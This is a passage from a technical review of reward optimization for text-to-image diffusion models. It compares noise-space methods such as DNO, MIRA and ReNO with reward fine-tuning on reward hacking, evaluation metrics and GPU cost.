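Zhai and colleagues tested MIRA-DPO on JPEG compressibility with the prompts "blue pig" and "yellow rabbit". After 50 updates, DNO's images were almost blank, while MIRA-DPO's still showed the animals and were much more compressible than at the start. This may be because lowering S happens to simplify the image. Two examples with one reward aren't enough to show that the method would work for human preferences.

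### Three kinds of closeness

The claim that constraining the noise is insufficient could refer to three different constraints.

| What stays close | How to measure it | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| z to the original vector z₀ | ‖z − z₀‖ | Little, if the generator is very sensitive |
| z to typical noise | Length, mean, correlations, spectrum | Nothing strict, but the generator receives familiar input |
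| The distribution of z to a Gaussian | KL(q‖p₀) over many starting noises | The distribution of images stays at least as close |

How far z moves does not determine whether it remains typical noise. Two independent FLUX-sized noise samples are usually 362 apart, yet both are typical and produce normal, though different, images. The faint alternating pattern discussed earlier moves z by only 25.6 but makes it highly atypical.

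MIRA's proposition undermines only the first constraint. Zhai and colleagues describe earlier work as limiting the size of noise updates, but DNO's penalty checks whether the noise still looks Gaussian, not how far it is from z₀. The spectral methods also check whether the noise looks Gaussian. A small change in the noise can produce a very different image, but this isn't an objection to these methods because a different image isn't necessarily a worse one, a fact that best-of-N sampling relies on. The KL inequality from the previous section shows that the third constraint provides the kind of guarantee that MIRA seeks, although the guarantee applies to a distribution and not to a single optimized vector.

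A better objection is that an optimizer limited to typical noise can still exploit the reward model's mistakes about normal images. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) provide a direct test in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. They drew ordinary Gaussian noises for FLUX.1-dev, a many-step generator, and kept the highest-scoring of roughly 96 images.

Selecting candidates by Aesthetic Score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. On T2I-CompBench, with about 64 candidates, texture binding fell from 0.629 to 0.583. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking and explain that the Aesthetic Score often favours highly stylized images that depart from the prompt. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) warns of the same bias in an image generator that doesn't use diffusion,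 so the cause is the reward model, not the noise.

But the damage was mild. When a language model rated the FLUX images on five qualities, those selected by Aesthetic Score received 86.04 out of 100, compared with 84.29 without selection. Using typical noise therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it may limit how bad the images get. That limit is less certain for gradient methods, because they can find normal-looking noises that random sampling would almost never produce.

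### The evidence for MIRA

Zhai and colleagues ran MIRA and DNO for 50 updates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 sampling steps. For each column below, they optimized that column's reward in separate runs on the animal prompts.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.37 | 0.278 | 20.39 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 0.321 | 21.37 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
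| DNO | 9.04 | 0.287 | 25.57 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 0.285 | 21.16 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

MIRA achieved about 8% of DNO's gain on the Aesthetic Score and scored below best-of-50 on all three preference rewards. Its images stayed much closer to the original model's than DNO's did. CMMD, a distance between the CLIP features of two sets of images, was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO, measured against 900 unoptimized images. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since MIRA changed the Aesthetic Score so little.

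People preferred the less optimized images. One hundred volunteers compared up to 50 pairs of images that MIRA and DNO had optimized for the Aesthetic Score, and chose MIRA's 80.3% of the time, counting "neither or both" as half a vote. But DNO's images had an average Aesthetic Score of 9.04, close to the top of the nominal scale, so they were probably badly over-optimized. The study doesn't show whether people would also prefer MIRA's images to those from best-of-50 or from DNO with fewer updates.

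Another study used SDXL, 50 prompts from the HPSv2 dataset and HPSv2 as the reward. MIRA's share against DNO was only 55.75%. The generator, prompts and reward all changed, so any of them could explain the smaller lead. With only 50 prompts, the lead may also be partly due to chance. People preferred MIRA to ReNO 63.35% of the time on SDXL-Turbo with the same prompts and reward.

Zhai and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose between images. The table gives MIRA's win rate (%) when each method optimized or selected for the Aesthetic Score. InitNO chooses noise using the generator's attention to words in the prompt, and DyMO steers sampling with attention and preference scores.

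| Opponent | One animal | Two animals | Animal and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | 80.0 | 77.3 | 68.1 |
| Best-of-50 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 54.9 |
| InitNO | 61.1 | 65.2 | 57.6 |
| DyMO | 53.9 | 56.1 | 46.5 |

MIRA lost to DyMO on prompts with an animal and an object, and its two wins over DyMO are within about one standard error of a tie. It beat three fine-tuned models, with win rates between 55% and 73%. When every method had the same time per image, MIRA won 37.8% of comparisons with DAS, which runs several candidates in parallel and resamples them by reward. It narrowly beat best-of-50 (53.3%) and two other sampling methods, CoDe (55.6%) and FK Steering (57.8%). Each equal-time comparison used 45 prompts, so a win rate up to 15 points from 50% could be due to chance.

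The brightness and darkness results are better evidence for MIRA because it achieved about 85% of DNO's gain in both rewards, and GPT-4o still preferred MIRA to DNO in all six comparisons, by 58% to 78%. Because the rewards were nearly equal, MIRA's advantage can't come mainly from optimizing less. But these rewards are much cruder than a preference model, and a fully white or black image maximizes them.

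DNO's Aesthetic Score increased with the number of sampling steps, while MIRA's stayed almost flat. Zhai and colleagues treat this as another sign of reward hacking. But each extra step gives DNO another noise array to optimize, so its reward should rise even if the images really improved.

### The evidence for noise constraints

DNO does better in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues that compared it with best-of-10. It raised all four held-out scores:

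| Method | HPSv2 (optimized) | PickScore | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.02 |
| Best-of-10 | 27.48 | 21.35 | 30.21 | 76.92 | 0.57 |
| DNO | 33.70 | 22.29 | 30.21 | 76.66 | 0.59 |

DNO scores much higher than best-of-10 on HPSv2, but of the other measures, only PickScore, another CLIP-based preference model, shows a clear gain over best-of-10. Most of the extra reward therefore did not carry over to the other measures, though it didn't lower them either.

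DNO's HPSv2 gain of about 10 points is also hard to reconcile with MIRA's table, where DNO gained 0.9 points on the same scale and best-of-50 easily beat it. DNO may have needed different settings in that comparison, which would make it a weak baseline for HPSv2.

Null-TTA's results are less favourable to noise optimization. With PickScore as the reward, DNO raised PickScore from 0.218 to 0.289, but ImageReward rose only from 0.34 to 0.40 and the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.23 to 5.08. Null-TTA reached a PickScore of 0.315, an ImageReward of 0.95 and an Aesthetic Score of 5.43. The Null-TTA paper argues that noise can raise a reward through meaningless patterns, while changes to a text embedding tend to alter the image's content. But Null-TTA also generates several candidates at every sampling step and keeps the best, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimizing a text embedding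 instead of noise.

The strongest evidence that a noise constraint can work comes from Hwang and Sung, whose projection method raised FLUX's Aesthetic Score by almost three points without lowering the held-out scores. Constraining the noise therefore doesn't always fail once the reward rises substantially. However, the held-out scores barely rose either, so although they don't suggest that the images got worse, they are little evidence that people would find them better.

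No published study appears to compare the projection method directly with MIRA. Hwang and Sung compare their method with other noise constraints, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses best-of-N, ReNO and ZeNO as its baselines for optimization at generation time. The existing results can't substitute for a direct comparison because only MIRA has human ratings, and its gains in preference rewards are small while the projection method's are large.

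### What each measure can detect

A fall in a held-out reward model's score suggests that the optimizer found features that only the target model scores highly, but it isn't conclusive, because the two models may measure different qualities. A rise is weaker evidence that the images improved, because reward models built on CLIP may share the same flaws.

Prompt-match scores are good at detecting a missing animal or a wrong colour. After optimization for the Aesthetic Score, MIRA had a CLIPScore of 25.96 and DNO had 22.96, which supports the claim that DNO's images had drifted from their prompts. But when Ma and colleagues selected images by CLIPScore, the CLIPScore rose from 0.71 to 0.82 while the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.79 to 5.68.

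CMMD, like FID, measures only how much a set of images has changed. An optimizer that made every image more beautiful would score worse than one that did nothing, which would score almost perfectly, so these metrics are useful only alongside a measure of improvement.

A language model acting as judge can assess several qualities at once, but the result depends on its instructions. Zhai and colleagues told GPT-4o to favour the higher reward without sacrificing fidelity to the prompt, then to avoid vibrant colours, extreme sharpening, stylized shapes and completely white or black images. These are largely the faults they had observed in DNO's images. Ma and colleagues used a judge that gave credit for originality and emotional resonance, which could favour a stylized picture, so the two judges might well disagree about the same image.

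Human choices come closest to what the reward models are meant to predict, and MIRA's volunteers answered a more neutral question about which image they would prefer to receive. But a single preference combines judgments of prompt match, beauty and realism. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports win rates for separate qualities and found that fine-tuning on PickScore tends to reduce image quality.

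Comparing one pair of images at a time also misses a loss of diversity. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that reward hacking is inevitable and treats this loss as its main symptom. But high diversity doesn't prove that the images are good, since a set of images that were each broken in a different way would also be diverse.

### A more convincing test

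A direct test would compare DNO, the projection method, MIRA, unconstrained optimization and best-of-N using the same generator, prompts, starting noises and reward model. It would vary the strength of each method over a wide range.

The most important test would compare constrained and unconstrained runs at equal rewards. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, runs with a KL penalty seemed to resist reward hacking, but once they reached similar rewards to runs without it, their images had similar faults. The penalty had mainly slowed reward hacking down. MIRA's success on the Aesthetic Score could have the same explanation.

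Other fine-tuning studies already make comparisons like this. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained every method until its Aesthetic Score approached 6.0, then compared the other scores. *iADD* (2026) measured diversity at a fixed reward, then reward at a fixed diversity. Comparing methods at equal computation is also useful. *NoiseTilt* (2026) gave DNO and its own method 500 network evaluations each, and DNO reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.77, far below the 9.04 in MIRA's experiment. But counting only forward evaluations favours DNO, because it leaves out the computation used for backpropagation.

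Best-of-N would be an especially useful control, since all its images come from ordinary noise. If an optimized image looks worse than a best-of-N image with the same reward, the optimizer has probably made the image worse in some way besides selecting for the reward model's mistakes. If they look equally bad, a stricter noise constraint is unlikely to help. This comparison works only for rewards that best-of-N can reach, so at higher rewards the constrained methods would have to be compared with each other.

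To test whether noise constraints are enough, researchers could also add an image penalty to the projection method. The penalty would need to measure a real difference between images, unlike S₀ − S. If people preferred the images from the combined method to those from projection alone at the same reward, projection alone would not be enough.

The human study would have to be larger than MIRA's. With one vote per prompt, it takes about 400 prompts for a 55% preference to be two standard errors above a tie, and more votes on the same 50 prompts wouldn't remove the uncertainty about other prompts. Raters should judge prompt match, attractiveness and realism separately, compare the results with unoptimized images as well, and see several images for some prompts. At least one held-out reward model should not use CLIP, and an object detector could independently check whether the images contain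 the objects in the prompts.

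## Cost compared with fine-tuning the model

A developer pays for reward fine-tuning once, whereas noise optimization adds a smaller cost to every image. Let F be the GPU time that it takes to fine-tune a generator for one reward, and s the extra GPU time that noise optimization adds to each image. Fine-tuning becomes the cheaper option once the number of images made with that reward exceeds

N = F/s

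A new reward requires another F, but a new prompt doesn't, as long as the training carries over to it.

The formula leaves out memory, which determines what hardware can do the work, and waiting time. Fine-tuning can run on many GPUs before anyone requests an image, but noise optimization runs after the request, so the user has to wait for it to finish.

### DNO's comparison in 2024

Tang and colleagues compared DNO with three fine-tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DDPO uses reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward's value for each image. AlignProp backpropagates the reward's gradient into the weights, and SPIN learns from a fixed set of preferences. All times are for a single A800 GPU.

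| Method | Time | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2 seconds per image | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| DNO | 1 minute per image | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 minutes per image | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 minutes per image | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes per image | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| SPIN | About 20 hours, once | 6.25 | 0.276 | 22.00 |
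| DDPO | About 56 hours, once | 7.18 | 0.287 | not given |
| AlignProp | About 12 hours, once | 8.94 | 0.330 | not given |

At 5 minutes per image, DNO could produce 144 images in the 12 hours AlignProp took to fine-tune the model. AlignProp also scored slightly higher than DNO, so it was the better choice for anyone who wanted more than about 144 images with the same reward. DNO compares better with DDPO, whose Aesthetic Score it matched in 3 minutes per image. At that rate, DNO could produce 1,120 images in the 56 hours DDPO took.

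Each DNO update takes less time with a shorter sampler. With the time fixed at one minute, going from 50 sampling steps to 20 therefore raised the Aesthetic Score from 5.75 to 6.77 and PickScore from 21.25 to 23.69. That PickScore is higher than the one the 50-step version reached in three minutes.

Methods with equal scores in this table may still differ in image quality. DNO's scores are for the reward it optimized, and the table has no held-out scores for the fine-tuned models. An Aesthetic Score near 9 can also indicate worse images. In the MIRA study, people usually preferred MIRA's lower-scoring images to DNO's, and GPT-4o preferred them to images from three fine-tuned models.

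### Time and memory with one-step generators

ReNO reduced the time per image from minutes to seconds. Eyring and colleagues timed 50 updates with all four reward models on an A100 GPU.

| Generator | Parameters | Image width | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.86 billion | 512 pixels | 20 seconds | 15 GB |
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.6 billion | 512 pixels | 25 seconds | 25 GB |
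| SDXL-Turbo | 2.6 billion | 512 pixels | 30 seconds | 21 GB |
| FLUX-schnell | 12 billion | 512 pixels | 30 seconds | 50 GB |
| HyperSDXL | 2.6 billion | 1024 pixels | 50 seconds | 39 GB |

FLUX-schnell has 14 times as many parameters as SD-Turbo but takes only 1.5 times as long, so the generator can't account for most of the time with the smaller models. The reward models account for much of the remaining time. With CLIPScore as the only reward, SD-Turbo needed half the time and a third less memory. Counting only generator calls (NFE) therefore understates how long it takes to optimize noise for a small generator.

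Memory use also depends on image size. HyperSDXL and SDXL-Turbo have the same number of parameters, but HyperSDXL generates images with four times as many pixels and needs almost twice the memory. These figures already reflect the use of 16-bit arithmetic and a software technique that reduces memory use by about 15%.

Even so, ReNO can be a better use of time than a slower generator. SDXL takes about 7 seconds to make an image in 50 steps, which is enough time for about 17 ReNO updates on SD-Turbo. Given the same 7 seconds, SD-Turbo with ReNO scored well above SDXL on the attribute-binding part of T2I-CompBench. PixArt-α, which also took about 7 seconds with 20 steps, scored slightly below SD-Turbo with ReNO. The comparison does not equalize memory use, and the benchmark's BLIP-based checks may favour images optimized for ImageReward.

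### Fine-tuning costs in 2025 and 2026

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) introduced a widely used RL fine-tuning method that is newer than DDPO. It adds randomness to a deterministic sampler so that training can explore different images for the same prompt and learn from their rewards. The method raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, with GenEval's own object detector as the reward. Generating the training images in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

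Fine-tuning still took a lot of compute. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) puts the training time for Flow-GRPO's GenEval model at about 2,000 A800 GPU-hours, and for a newer method at about 90 hours on the faster H100.

*FlowAWR* (2026) reports 0.23 GPU-hours per update with PickScore as the reward, 57% less than the earlier method TempFlow-GRPO. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take about 230 GPU-hours. But some of the reported savings may come from more efficient code. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found large overheads in the official Flow-GRPO code and separately estimated each method's speed without them.

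The GPU-hours for one successful run also leave out the experiments needed to find good settings. The main results of *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which cover three generators and several methods and rewards, took about 90,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 140,000. Few developers would need to repeat all that, but someone who fine-tunes for a new reward will probably need more than one run.

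A developer who fine-tunes a many-step model and then wants a few-step or one-step version needs additional compute to distill it. *WTF?!* (2026), which compares methods on a machine with eight H100s, excludes both pre-training and any later distillation from its GPU-hours.

### How many images pay for the training

The table converts 100 GPU-hours of training into images made with each search method.

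| Method | Extra time per image | Images per 100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DNO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 minutes | 1,200 |
| Projected gradient and noise, FLUX, 60 updates | 70 seconds | 5,100 |
| ReNO, FLUX-schnell | 30 seconds | 12,000 |
| Best-of-16, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 27 seconds | 13,400 |
| ReNO, SD-Turbo | 20 seconds | 18,000 |

The best-of-16 figure comes from Bhatnagar, who calculated that 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training save as much compute as they use after about 134,000 prompts. ReNO, at 30 seconds per image, could produce 240,000 images in the 2,000 hours Flow-GRPO needs for training, and about 10,800 in the newer method's 90 hours. These figures are rough because the GPUs, generators and rewards differ, but they suggest that fine-tuning uses less compute for a busy image service, and noise optimization uses less for someone who wants a few hundred images.

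A break-even calculation also assumes that the two methods give equally good results. Bhatnagar tested this for Flow-GRPO and best-of-N on 398 new prompts, counting an image as correct if it contained what the prompt specified. Best-of-16 used a vision-language model to choose among 16 images from the original generator. In two checks by human judges, it was 5.5 and 6.5 points less accurate than a single image from the fine-tuned model.

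The average combines prompts with very different results. On prompts that didn't specify positions, which made up four fifths of the total, best-of-16 was about as accurate as one image from the fine-tuned model. On prompts that did, a person looking through 8 images from the original model found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts, while one image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%. The fine-tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the original missed in 128 attempts. The original solved half of those when given 1,024 attempts.

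For some prompts, random search can't realistically replace fine-tuning. Gradient-based noise optimization might find images that random search misses, but the study didn't test it. ReNO made only small gains on object positions, which is not encouraging, but its reward models judge positions poorly, while Flow-GRPO's reward checked them directly.

The result also depended on the judge. The fine-tuned model's lead was almost twice as large with an object detector similar to Flow-GRPO's reward as with human judges in the first check. There was no difference when the judge was a vision-language model similar to the one that chose the images.

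### Training a noise correction instead

Learned noise corrections such as HyperNoise and LeNO also require training in advance. Hwang and Sung put HyperNoise's training at tens of GPU-hours, compared with hundreds for RL fine-tuning.

Counting generated images gives another estimate. Eyring and colleagues trained HyperNoise on six H100s for about 25 passes over 70,000 prompts, or about 1.75 million images. ReNO generates 50 images for each one it returns, so training HyperNoise uses as many images as about 35,000 runs of ReNO. Once trained, HyperNoise adds about 0.1 seconds per image but achieves only about half of ReNO's improvement.

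LeNO trains for 5,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for HyperNoise in the same study. Kim and colleagues generate 32 images for each of 16 prompts in every LeNO update, so taking 12 times fewer steps doesn't mean using 12 times less compute. If every step uses new images, training takes 2.56 million of them, the same number as 3,200 ZeNO searches at 800 images each. However, all of LeNO's experiments ran on consumer RTX 4090 cards with 24 GB of memory.

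#### HyperNoise and direct fine-tuning

Eyring and colleagues also fine-tuned SANA-Sprint directly, using the same four rewards, the same prompts and the same number of adapter parameters as for HyperNoise. The table gives GenEval scores.

| Sampling steps | No training | Direct fine-tuning | HyperNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

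Direct fine-tuning made the generator worse, and its images contained obvious artifacts. Eyring and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which they argue HyperNoise avoids by penalizing changes to the noise.

But only one of the two methods was trained with a penalty to keep it close to the original model. Direct fine-tuning had none, because a KL penalty on the images of a one-step generator is impractical to compute. Its learning rate may also have been poorly chosen. Both methods used 0.001, but in the redness test Eyring and colleagues had lowered the rate for direct fine-tuning to 0.0001 because the model otherwise collapsed to pure red images.

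Direct fine-tuning may also overfit the reward. Spare capacity does not appear to be the main cause, because reducing the adapter rank from 128 to 8 lowered the one-step score from 0.67 to 0.59. The experiment shows that HyperNoise works better than simple fine-tuning of a one-step generator, but it does not show that HyperNoise would beat carefully regularized fine-tuning.

#### A reward that is expensive to compute

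Training in advance makes up for the compute it uses soonest when the reward takes a lot of compute to evaluate. Kim and colleagues tested LeNO on a generator of protein backbones, the three-dimensional chains that determine a protein's overall shape. To score a backbone, one program generates amino-acid sequences that might fold into it, and another predicts how each sequence would fold. The backbone counts as designable if a predicted structure is within 2 ångströms of it on average. Because separate programs compute the reward, it provides no gradient for HyperNoise to use.

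ZeNO searched for each backbone with 30 updates of 16 candidates, which takes 480 reward queries. LeNO trained for 1,000 iterations of 36 candidates, or 36,000 queries, and needs none afterwards. LeNO's training therefore used as many queries as ZeNO uses for 75 backbones.

| Generator and method | Share designable | Average error (ångströms) | Queries per backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMF-M | 0.15 | 4.91 | 0 |
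| RMF-M with ZeNO | 0.28 | 3.54 | 480 |
| RMF-M with LeNO | 0.31 | 3.27 | 0 |
| RMF-L | 0.29 | 3.38 | 0 |
| RMF-L with ZeNO | 0.40 | 2.60 | 480 |
| RMF-L with LeNO | 0.42 | 2.95 | 0 |

With both generators, LeNO produced slightly more designable backbones than ZeNO, although ZeNO had the lower average error with the larger generator. In the image experiments, LeNO scored lower than ZeNO on every reward. ZeNO's search was shorter for proteins, with 480 candidates instead of 800, and proteins may also have more in common with each other than image prompts do. LeNO's backbones were slightly more alike than the original generator's.

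### Differences that GPU-hours don't capture

**Unseen prompts.** A fine-tuned model has to generalize from its training prompts, and early work sometimes used fewer than 50. Newer results make this less of a concern. After the *Flow-GRPO* model was trained on 60 kinds of object, its score on GenEval prompts with 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on prompts for two to four objects, its success rate at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%. These tests used the same style of prompt as the training, so they don't show that a preference reward would generalize as well to unusual requests.

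With noise optimization, a user can change the reward, or the weights in a mixture of rewards, from one image to the next. Fine-tuning is less flexible, but it can learn directly from people's choices. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, one author trained a model by choosing the better image in each of 3,200 pairs, which took about four hours. Noise optimization would need a person to make new choices for every image.

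Fine-tuning requires permission to change the model's weights and enough memory to do so. Tang and colleagues estimate that it typically takes four to eight A100-class GPUs, while DNO used less than 15 GB of memory on one. Gradient-based noise optimization still needs access to the weights for backpropagation. Gradient-free methods such as ZeNO only need to set the starting noise and see the resulting image, so they could work through an online service that lets users set the noise.

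If reward hacking spoils an image during noise optimization, the user can discard it and start again with the same generator, whereas reward hacking during fine-tuning affects every image the model makes. In *Flow-GRPO*, training on PickScore without a KL penalty made the model settle on a single style and produce almost identical images from different starting noises. Training on GenEval without the penalty lowered an image-quality score from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the score fell only to 4.01, and GenEval still reached 0.95.

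A developer can test a fine-tuned model thoroughly before releasing it and go back to the old weights if something is wrong. Noise optimization can fail on any new image, and often nobody checks the result. If a reward model consistently overrates one style, optimizing every image against that reward model will keep producing that style, even though the diffusion model's weights never change. A network trained to correct the starting noise also has its flaws built in, but a developer can switch it off.

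### Using both together

Hwang and Sung describe fine-tuning and noise optimization as complementary, because a fine-tuned model can still benefit from a better starting noise. HyperSDXL provides some evidence for this. Its developers had already fine-tuned it on rewards during distillation, but in tests by Eyring and colleagues, ReNO still raised its GenEval score by 0.09, to 0.65. SDXL-Turbo, which has the same number of parameters but no reward fine-tuning, also reached 0.65 with ReNO, so the earlier fine-tuning gave HyperSDXL no visible advantage after noise optimization. The two models also differ in image size and distillation method, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

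Bhatnagar found that choosing among several images also made the fine-tuned model more accurate, which is further evidence that searching still helps after fine-tuning.

Using the same reward twice also increases the risk of reward hacking. Suppose fine-tuning ideally multiplies each image's probability by exp(r/λ₁), and sampling from a tilted noise distribution then multiplies it by exp(r/λ₂). Apart from a constant, the combined factor is

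exp(r/λ₁) · exp(r/λ₂) = exp(r(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂))

If λ is 0.5 for both fine-tuning and noise optimization, an image that the reward model overrates by 0.5 becomes 2.7 times too common after fine-tuning alone and 7.4 times too common after both. Using a different reward model for the noise avoids compounding the error, unless the two reward models share it.
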